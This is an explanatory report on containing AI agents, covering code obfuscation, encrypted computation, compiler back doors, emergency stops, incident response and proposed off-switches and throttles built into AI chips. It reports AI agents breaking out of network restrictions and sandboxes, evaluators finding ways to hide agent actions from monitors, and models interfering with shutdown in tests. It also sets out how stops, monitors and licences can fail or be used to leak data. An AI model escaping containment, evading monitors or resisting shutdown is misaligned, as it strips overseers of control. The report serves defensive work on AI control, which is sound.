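Developers can obfuscate a binary, scrambling its code without changing what it does, to make it harder to read. Intezer recommends obfuscation to software companies, but says only that it will "raise the bar" for AI agents.

The basic weakness of ordinary obfuscation is that a program that encrypts its own code must decrypt it before the processor can run it, so the program must contain the keys or have a way to obtain them. The XLoader malware family uses several layers of encryption and hides a different key for each layer elsewhere in the program. Bukhteyev (2025), of the security company Check Point, found that generative AI cut the time needed to analyze XLoader from days to hours.

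A stronger form, virtual black-box obfuscation, would let someone who has the scrambled code learn only what they could learn by choosing inputs and observing outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program.

Their proof constructs a program that gives itself away. In simplified form, the program contains a random 256-bit password and a random reply, and it does two things:

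1. If the input is the password, it returns the reply.
2. If the input is another program, it runs that program on the password. If the result is the correct reply, it reveals a secret.

Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself. The copy returns the correct reply, so the program outputs the secret. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has no copy to submit and only a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing the password. Having the code therefore always lets someone learn more than they could from the program's inputs and outputs.

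This program is contrived, and the result doesn't rule out strong obfuscation for particular kinds of program, such as password checks. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first general method in 2013. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021), Jain, Lin and Sahai based a method on assumptions that cryptographers consider much more solid.

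Applying this to the payroll function would hide whether the programmer wrote `hours + overtime` or `2 * hours - 40`, but not the threshold, because anyone can run the function and see that 40 hours return 40 and 41 return 42. These methods were also far too slow for ordinary software. Even a fast version would not contain an agent, because scrambling a program does not limit what the program can do.

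### Running an AI on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. For example, suppose the payroll company adds a secret number, 7,000, to each of two salaries and sends the results to a contractor. The contractor adds them together without learning either salary, and the company subtracts 14,000 to get the true total. This method handles only addition and is not secure in practice. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first secure scheme that could handle any computation.

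Paul Christiano, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), proposed using homomorphic encryption to contain an untrusted AI. The AI's program and data would stay encrypted while it ran, and the key would be kept on a different computer. A trusted execution environment also hides a program from its host, but the processor decrypts the data to work on it. In Christiano's box, the host's processor never has the decrypted data.

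This would close several routes out. The computer carries out the same operations whatever the AI is calculating, so the AI can't send signals through timing or the load on the machine. The AI would also struggle to exploit a hardware flaw, because it can't choose the encrypted bits that the processor handles.

The output remains a risk because someone has to decrypt it for the AI to be useful. Christiano proposed putting a checking program inside the encryption, which would release only results that passed an automatic safety test. No such test exists for open-ended work. Encryption also hides the AI's intermediate steps, which are useful evidence of what it is trying to do.

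The computation is also very slow. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on an encrypted input. This takes a few milliseconds without encryption, so encryption slowed it roughly 100,000-fold. At that rate, a response that normally takes the payroll agent one second would take more than a day. The agent would also have to send out every command for decryption before the virtual machine could run it, which would reopen the channel the box was meant to close.

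### When a binary does not match its source

Hidden source code is also a problem for the people containing an AI system. Suppose the payroll company reviews the source code of its network filter and finds no fault. The binary it actually runs might still do something else.

Reading a program's source code does not always show what the compiled program will do. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that detects when it is compiling the program that checks users' passwords and adds a back door. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code and adds the code for both changes to the new compiler. Once such a compiler is in place, its author can remove every trace of the tampering from the source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the tampered compiler gets another tampered compiler.

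Reproducible builds address part of this problem. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date or the order in which the computer lists files, so that the same source and tools always produce the same bytes. Several organisations can then compile the source independently and compare hashes. If someone has tampered with one organisation's build machine, that organisation's hash will differ from the others. A signature alone wouldn't reveal this, because the developer might unknowingly sign the altered program.

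But if every organisation uses the same tampered compiler, they will all get the same wrong result. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a check that uses a second, independent compiler. To test compiler A, which its developers built by compiling its source with A itself:

1. Compile A's source with the independent compiler. The result should behave as A's source describes, although its bytes will differ from A's.
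2. Use that result to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the new binary with the copy of A that people actually use.

If no one has tampered with A, then A and the program from step 1 come from the same source code, so they should produce identical output when they compile the same code. If the final binaries match, A corresponds to its source, provided the build is reproducible and the independent compiler doesn't contain a matching trick. A difference means someone has tampered with A or one of these conditions is false.

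Neural networks have no practical equivalent. Rebuilding the weights would mean repeating the training with exactly the same data and order of calculations, which is far too expensive for a routine check.

### Auditing a binary

AI decompilation can help auditors too. If recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the payroll company's network filter, the company can study that source without relying on the supplier's version. A match doesn't rule out a back door, however, because a compiler like Thompson's could add the same one to both programs.

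If recovered source does not match byte for byte, an auditor who reads only that source could conclude that a dangerous program is safe. Liu, Raff and Micinski also tested 287 functions with known security flaws. In 25 of them (8.7%), one AI decompiler's output compiled but no longer crashed on the input that had exposed the flaw.

A compiled program is still useful for containment because it is fixed, so the company can hash it, sign it and compare it with an independent build. Keeping the source private adds some delay, but the game projects suggest that the delay may now be only days or months for a capable AI. The payroll company should keep keys and passwords out of the binary, since an agent that can read the file may find them.

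## How emergency stops work and fail

The protections described so far are meant to prevent a harmful event, while an emergency stop limits how long one lasts. Railways and factories have relied on emergency stops for about a century, and engineers know a good deal about how these devices fail.

### Five kinds of stop

People call many different devices "kill switches". They differ mainly in what sets them off.

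| Device | What sets it off | Familiar example | Version for the payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person who notices danger | The red button on a factory machine | An administrator's command that ends the virtual machine |
| Interlock | An unsafe condition | A microwave oven that cannot run with its door open | A release system that refuses any patch while a test is failing |
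| Watchdog timer | No signal from the software in time | A circuit that restarts a frozen controller | The hypervisor ends the virtual machine if the harness stops reporting |
| Dead-man's switch | No signal from a person in time | A pedal that a train driver must keep pressed | The agent's permission to run expires every hour unless someone renews it |
| Physical disconnect | A person who breaks a circuit | A switch that cuts power to a microphone | Someone unplugs the server's network cable |

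A watchdog timer detects only that the signal has stopped, so it won't trigger if a harness keeps sending the signal while carrying out harmful commands. A dead-man's switch can also fail to trigger. When a train driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, the weight of the driver's legs probably held the pedal down, and the train derailed at speed.

A physical disconnect is the hardest of the five for software to defeat. On recent Apple laptops, closing the lid disconnects the built-in microphone in hardware, so no program can switch it back on, whatever its privileges. But the disconnect affects only that microphone, so a phone on the same desk can still record the conversation.

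### Cutting power and stopping in order

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

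Cutting the power can stop a machine more slowly than braking it with its motor. A heavy rotor may coast for minutes without power, whereas its motor could have braked it in seconds. Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet, for example, drops its load when the current fails.

For the payroll agent, a Category 0 stop means the hypervisor ends the virtual machine immediately. Any file being written is left incomplete, and the contents of memory, which might have shown what the agent was doing, are lost. In a Category 1 stop, the harness accepts no new tool calls, lets the current command finish and saves its logs before the hypervisor ends the machine. This preserves more data, but it also gives a harmful command time to finish, and it relies on a harness that the agent may have altered. A time limit is a reasonable compromise. For example,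 Docker, a widely used container system, by default signals a program to exit and kills it if it is still running 10 seconds later.

Freezing the virtual machine with its memory intact is the closest equivalent to a Category 2 stop. This suits an investigation, but a single command would set the agent running again.

### What a stop leaves to others

An emergency stop guarantees that once something triggers it, the component it controls stops. For that to prevent harm, several other things have to go right:

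- A person or a monitor detects the problem.
- A person or an automatic rule decides to stop the system.
- The trigger works.
- The stop covers every running copy, and every program those copies have started.
- The system is safe once it has stopped.
- Nothing restarts it before engineers understand the cause.

A trigger is idle nearly all the time, so a fault in it is easy to overlook. If faults arise at a rate of λ per year and only testing reveals them, a trigger that engineers test every *T* years, repairing any faults they find, will be broken about λ*T*/2 of the time. At one fault every five years, a trigger tested yearly has about a 10% chance of failing when someone needs it. Monthly testing reduces this to under 1%.

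An emergency stop can't easily cover every part of an AI system because the parts run in different places. If an operator shuts down the payroll agent's virtual machine, the model keeps running. A script that the agent has already started will also keep running after the model is stopped.

Speed matters as well:

total delay = detection + decision + action.

An emergency stop prevents a harm only if the total delay before it takes effect is shorter than the time the harm takes. It can't reverse what has already happened. OpenAI warns developers in its documentation that an action may be complete before its monitoring flags a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions.

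### The training run of 20 September 2026

An agent in training at OpenAI was supposed to complete a search task without internet access, but it used a gap in a network restriction to send questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

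The agent therefore had access for roughly 162 minutes. Detection took 12 of those minutes, and a working automatic stop would have eliminated nearly all the rest.

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was of this kind, it came well within the target, but the pause came about two hours late.

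The rule rightly makes pausing the default when there is uncertainty. Its weakness is that it relies on people to carry it out, and in September the run continued long after someone had seen the alert.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes two relevant assumptions from the company's safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to proceed. The first, that the model could not access the live internet, was false. The second was that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and it did. Neither assumption covered stopping the run after an alert.

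The damage appears to have been slight. According to NDTV Profit, the agent asked the chatbot a simple test question and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. But the delay would have been just as long if the agent had sent something more valuable or done something more dangerous. At a kilobit per second, 162 minutes is enough to send about 1.2 megabytes, and even the 12 minutes before the alert would have been more than enough to send an encryption key.

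OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an incident of unauthorised internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this was the first such incident the company had reported since its August security improvements, which suggests those improvements were insufficient. OpenAI decided not to restart until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked the system again to look for others.

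The repairs added two layers of network blocking and a list of approved sites for web requests, and changed the monitoring and shutdown systems. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The model involved did not return to training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a new run instead, with additional alignment improvements.

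### Permission to keep running

By November, OpenAI had a central system called Control Room that works much like a dead-man's switch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that every research task has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces a response. Once someone stops the task, Control Room denies permission. The model that monitors frontier training can also trigger a stop without waiting for a human decision.

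Generation stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay occurs because the software stores each permission briefly instead of requesting a new one for every response. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If detection took as long as it did in September and the automatic stop worked, the total delay would be under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem. Detecting the problem sooner would then matter much more than shortening the last 35 seconds.

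Control Room is also fail-safe. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models it covers fail until it recovers. In September, the run continued because of a fault in the automatic stop. With this design, losing the whole service would halt the run. The design doesn't cover every fault, because Control Room could be running and still wrongly grant permission, or someone could start a model that never requests permission. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

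How quickly a stop must work depends on the incident. OpenAI replayed the record of July's Hugging Face attack through its newer monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, so even a stop as slow as September's would have come in time to prevent the breach. An agent that already had a way into its target would leave far less time.

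The replay also favours the monitoring, because the engineers who expanded it already knew about the incident. The tests in which OpenAI's own agents attacked its research systems are better evidence. The agents reached the internet, but The Tribune reports that the company found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This does not rule out harder routes. The Straits Times reports that in an earlier review, outside evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

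### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in place.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that blocked this combination. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied mostly on software for this protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one of the same software errors was later found in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses. The software had seemed reliable partly because the Therac-20's hardware kept its errors from harming patients.

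In a 1986 accident in Texas, an operator corrected a typing error so quickly that the software missed part of the change. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended radiation dose in less than a second. Nobody could have pressed an emergency button in time. Preventing a harm that fast requires an interlock, which blocks the dangerous condition before it begins.

After the first overdose, the machine stopped itself and showed an error number that meant nothing to the operator. It had only paused treatment, which the operator could resume with one key press, instead of suspending it, which would have required a full reset. Operators saw minor faults so often that they routinely continued. This operator pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose.

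OpenAI's September run similarly depended on software, because its automatic stop was a program that could fail. A second stop should therefore share as little as possible with the first. If the payroll company's usual stop is a command to the harness, its backup could be a stop through the hypervisor. If that also fails, someone could switch off a network port without using the harness or the hypervisor.

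### The key in the safety controller

Hardware protection also depends on how people use it. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are separate from the computers that run a plant, and shut it down in dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure. The plant's controllers, a Triconex model made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key that prevents anyone from loading a new program when it is in the running position. Staff had left the key in the programming position, so the attackers, who were already in the plant's network, could load their own code.

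The attack came to light because the controllers failed safe. They have redundant processors that check one another, and when a check failed, the controllers shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident. If they had made no mistake, the plant might have kept running with safety controllers that would not act in an emergency.

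The key worked, but the protection relied on someone turning it back after maintenance, and nobody did. Operators can rely less on memory if an alarm sounds whenever the key is in the programming position. The payroll company can do something similar in software by making any permission to change the stop mechanism expire after an hour.

### False stops

A stop that is too sensitive wastes work, and one that is sensitive to the wrong things teaches people to ignore it, as the Therac-25's operators had learned to do. Deciding when to stop is a trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm if a real problem continues, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

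*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a false stop wastes $10,000 of computing time and a real incident would cost $1 million, the company should stop the system whenever the probability of a real incident is above about 1%, even though most stops would then be false.

A *p* of even 1% can be hard to reach when real incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, while a real incident happens once a month. In 30 days, it produces 300 false alerts and one real one, so *p* is about 0.3% and automatic stops would do more harm than good. If a more careful check removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps the real one, 16 alerts remain and *p* rises to about 6%. OpenAI's monitoring is similarly staged, with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power.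 The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers.

However, a second check lengthens the decision stage of the delay. A pause that preserves the run's state avoids this problem, because it makes *C* small and lets the company stop first and investigate afterwards.

### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Some systems have no safe stopped state. Cutting the power to an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air would be worse than most faults in them, so engineers provide backup systems that take over instead. Suppose the payroll company lets its agent run the monthly payments as well as repair the software, and someone stops it after 600 of 1,000 transfers. If the agent later restarts from the top of the list, it will pay 600 people twice, but if nobody restarts it, 400 people will go unpaid.

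The usual remedy is to design the work so that it can stop at any point. The payment system could give each transfer a unique number and reject any number it has already processed, so that a restart wouldn't pay anyone twice. The company should also keep a way to pay people without the agent. Otherwise, staff will be more reluctant to use the stop as the company grows more dependent on the agent.

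Anyone who can trigger an emergency stop can halt the business. If the design is fail-safe, so that the system shuts down when its controls fail, an attacker can also halt it by breaking the control system. This is a reason to protect the trigger carefully, but not to make it hard for authorised staff to reach.

### Legal and company requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, which in practice often means an orderly stop instead of a sudden loss of power. The Act sets no maximum delay. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

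The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the United States in July 2026, would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated response, in which a company might refuse new requests, reduce computing power or disable one capability before shutting a model down. The company might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which would help with systems that are dangerous to stop. The Department of Homeland Security could order these measures, but the company would carry them out.

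The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill would probably not have applied to the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the breach involved an unreleased model and began in a test. It would probably not have applied to the September run either, because that model was also internal.

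Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the department would have to consult other officials before issuing an order. This process is fast enough for a danger that lasts for weeks, but if the harm takes minutes, only the company's own stop can work in time.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was far more likely to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems with it than to stop an intrusion. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring orders to be proportionate. Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. This objection is stronger, because a company can have a shutdown mechanism that fails when staff need it, as OpenAI's did. California's governor signed an executive order on 18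 September that addresses this problem. According to Stan, it directs officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and test it regularly.

The largest practical difficulty for any such law may be shutting down every copy of a model. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run across many data centres, that these are built to survive the failure of any one part, and that the developer may not control all of them. Switches built into the chips, or power cuts to whole data centres, would act at a lower level but would still have to reach every copy.

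Microsoft has approached shutdown through the model's behaviour. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

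A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop safely because it can finish or undo its current step and hand over its work. In tests, some current models have interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task. How often this happens varies greatly with the model and its instructions. A stop that needs the model's cooperation makes the model part of the trusted computing base. The payroll company can let the agent take part in an orderly stop, but the hypervisor's time limit should not depend on anything the agent does.

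## Off-switches in AI chips and data centres

The payroll company can shut down its own virtual machine, but the model runs on accelerator servers in someone else's data centre. There are four ways to stop or slow the model there, ranging from cutting the building's power to limiting a single chip. The more targeted methods interrupt less of the data centre's other work but depend on more complicated mechanisms. The methods described here for disabling or slowing chips are so far only proposals.

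| Stop | Who triggers it | How soon it acts | What else it affects | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the building | Staff on site | Almost at once, if they cut the supply to the racks | Every customer's work, and perhaps the monitoring too | Backup power; a copy in another building |
| Disconnect servers | The operator's staff or an automatic monitor | Seconds | Everything else on those servers | Software that restarts the work elsewhere |
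| Disable chips | Whoever signs the chips' licences | When the current licence runs out, hours or days later | All other work on those chips | A stolen signing key; a flaw that all the chips share |
| Slow chips | A signed command, or a detector inside the chip | Under a millisecond after the chip accepts the trigger | All AI work on those chips, and some other work slightly | A blocked command; extra chips |

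### Cutting power and disconnecting servers

Cutting the grid supply does not stop a data centre, because batteries take over immediately and generators start soon afterwards. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at the same time and switch to backup power. To stop the computers, someone has to cut the supply between the batteries and the racks. Many data centres have an emergency button for this, intended mainly for fires.

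Cutting power to a data centre is guaranteed to stop every program running there, because no program can run without electricity. It does not stop programs running elsewhere, and every customer in the building loses whatever was in memory.

Operators can also switch off chosen servers. A server usually contains a small management computer that controls its main power and can receive commands over a separate network. Using this computer as an off-switch adds it and its firmware to the trusted computing base. The bigger difficulty is that the software running a large cluster treats a dead server as a fault and restarts its work on another, so an operator has to tell that software to stop the job before switching anything off.

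The payroll company can do neither of these things, but it can cancel the access key that its harness uses to call the model. The agent then gets no more replies, and other customers are unaffected. This is a better way to stop one misbehaving agent than anything built into a chip.

### How an embedded off-switch works

Switching off a server requires control of the building or its network. An off-switch inside the chip would also work on stolen or smuggled chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each accelerator. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip, and works only if it has recently received permission.

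The permission works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the part it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number that it has never used before.
3. Other circuits on the chip collect these numbers and send them to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a private key. The signed number is a licence.
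5. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is genuine and matches the number it sent, the block increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. A million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, would receive about 36 trillion licences over five years if every block received two a day. Even then, the probability that a new 128-bit number would match any of the old ones is only about 1 in 10²⁵. With public-key signatures, the chip also holds no secret for a thief to extract, because the private key never leaves the authoriser.

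### Why expiry is fail-safe

A chip with a remote stop command runs until it receives a message telling it to stop. Someone can keep it running by cutting the cable, shielding the chip from radio signals or moving it to an unknown address, because the message then never arrives. A chip that needs a licence runs only if it continues to receive messages, so a cut cable or a breakdown at the authoriser makes it stop. Unplugging the chip to carry it away also resets its allowance to zero.

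Licences can be slow to stop a chip. If an authoriser refuses to renew a daily licence, the chip may keep running for up to a day, or longer if it is working slowly, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. That could easily exceed the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to end its September run. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but shorter network failures would then also shut chips down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

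Licensing would also make an ordinary power cut more disruptive, because a data centre that lost all power would need a new licence for every chip before it could restart.

An off-switch in the chips is more useful against stolen models than against misbehaving agents. If thieves took the weights of the payroll agent's model and ran them on a warehouse full of smuggled accelerators, nobody could cancel their access key or unplug the machines, but the chips would stop if the authoriser refused to license them. If the payroll agent itself started sending salary records to a stranger, the model's provider could let its chips' licences expire, but the records would be sent long before the chips stopped, and every other customer using those chips would lose service.

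The authoriser has to know which chips to refuse, but in the main design the random number a chip produces does not identify it. A legitimate owner could submit numbers from a smuggled chip and leave one of its own chips idle. Limiting each owner's licences would cap total computing, but the authoriser would still need separate evidence of identity and location, such as attestation, to find the smuggled chip.

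### Cost, attackers and unsolved problems

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

Petrie assumes the adversary is a secret project with a billion dollars and expert engineers that wants to unlock chips in large numbers. A more ambitious version of the threat model adds a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. The defence relies on redundant blocks. If tampering with one block works 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruins the chip, someone who has to disable 5,000 blocks would succeed on only about one chip in 150.

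That calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in their shared design, a stolen signing key or a path through the chip that no block controls would defeat all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block that rely on different assumptions. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could have learned up to half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year if the block allowed only one attempt per second.

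The threat model covers the unlocking of 10,000 chips or more, which would matter for training a large model. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. An attacker who can afford to spend heavily on each chip, and to ruin many of them, might be able to unlock those 16.

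The exchange of licences could also be used to leak data. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, enough for roughly 600 random numbers of 128 bits. Ten thousand blocks with a number each would need 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a program that controlled the connection could send secrets in their place. At 10 kilobytes a day from each of 100,000 chips, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take nearly three years, but a single 10-kilobyte message could hold more than 300 encryption keys. Operators of air-gapped data centres would find even this small connection hard to accept.

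Nobody has reported building the design, so its support is graded "argued". Chipmakers would have to fit thousands of blocks into layouts that are already difficult, and a faulty block could disable a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Outsiders would also have to check the design and the handling of the keys, and examine a sample of finished chips by taking them apart under a microscope. All this would take years, and the new chips would then have to replace older ones.

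### Slowing AI and leaving other work alone

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes a milder intervention. Its circuits would restrict the parts of a chip's memory system that language models depend on most, slowing AI down while other programs keep running.

A language model uses a chip in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and repeatedly reuses data in the chip's main cache, so shrinking that cache slows this phase. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of this phase waiting for data, so delaying each cache access slows it further. The table shows how much performance the main calculation in each phase lost when each resource fell to an eighth of normal, or when the delay rose eightfold.

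| Restriction | Loss while processing the prompt | Loss while generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower replies from the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies per second from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. Ma and Forzani also ran six other programs, drawn from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The restrictions generally slowed these far less, although limiting access to the cores' own memory also slowed a physics simulation that relies on it. Turning off some of the cores, the more obvious approach, slowed nearly every program.

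These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, not a physical chip with the new circuits. Six sample programs are also a narrow test. A medical imaging program built on a neural network does much the same arithmetic as a language model, so it would probably slow down too.

Each restriction would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on such a chip. Switching a restriction on takes a single clock cycle, and performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long.

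If the provider slowed both phases fivefold, the payroll agent would keep working. If it spent about 70% of its time waiting for the model, as agents did in the Airlock tests, a 90-second task would take nearly six minutes. Investigators would gain time, but a single command that deletes a folder or uploads a key would still run at full speed, because it runs on the virtual machine's ordinary processor. Everyone else whose requests went to the same chips would also wait longer, because the circuits can separate AI from graphics but not one customer's AI from another's.

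Ma and Forzani assume that an AI may control all the software on the machine, and that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. Software cannot access the restrictions, so rewriting the model's code would gain little. An AI that switched to a smaller model to regain speed would be less capable, which is the intended effect. But an operator with spare unrestricted chips could make up for a fivefold slowdown by using five times as many chips.

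The weak point is what triggers the slowdown. In one version, a detector inside the chip would recognise dangerous behaviour, which depends on advances in interpreting what models do. In the other, a trusted authority would send a signed command, but this is not fail-safe because a chip that never receives the command keeps running at full speed. Combining the slowdown with expiring licences would help. A chip could slow its AI work when its licence ran out and stop only if no new licence came for several days, which would also make a network failure less damaging.

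### Copies that a switch does not reach

Even a perfect switch stops only the chips that contain it. It cannot delete weights that someone has copied to a disk, recall data that an agent has already sent, or affect a chip sold before the switch existed.

Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every Nvidia chip made from today had an off-switch and no old chips were retired, seven-eighths of that computing power could be switched off after two and a half years. The remaining eighth would equal today's entire stock, so it could run every model that runs on Nvidia chips now.

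To shut down the copies of a model, someone would have to find the chips, work out which of them are running it, and be able to stop each one. Finding the chips is the furthest along. Newer chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place can use this to locate them, by sending a chip a signal and measuring how long the authenticated reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

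Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The method also works only on chips that respond. If a smuggler keeps a chip disconnected, the only evidence is the missing response. Of these measures, only an expiring licence would then shut the chip down.

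Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is running. A hash of the weights would not reliably identify a stolen model, since a thief could change the hash by altering one weight, so investigators would probably have to inspect the machines or rely on the company that rents them out. Stopping the copies would then require legal authority in every country involved. If the developer has published the model's weights, there may be copies on thousands of privately owned machines, and shutting them all down would resemble an international police operation.

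### Who should hold the key

Supporters of built-in off-switches argue that they would help enforce export controls, because there would be little reason to buy smuggled chips that stopped working after a day. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, despite US export controls. Some shipments contain as many as 10,000 chips, enough to run more than 600 copies of a terabyte-sized model, and the US agency responsible has few staff to catch them.

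They also think licences could help enforce agreements between countries. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run can only ask its owner to stop, but a licence requirement lets the other countries withhold permission. Petrie imagines a laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to make biological weapons. Governments might then need to halt such work quickly, wherever the chips were.

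For this purpose, no single party should hold the key. Cryptography allows a rule under which any *k* of *n* parties must sign each licence. A thief would then need *k* keys to run chips without permission, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If three of five parties must sign, both numbers are three. If all five had to sign, theft would be much harder, but any one country could shut down everyone's chips, so the choice of *k* is political as well as technical.

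In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches, and listed medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its processors. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). Reber compared them to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government decrypt private conversations.

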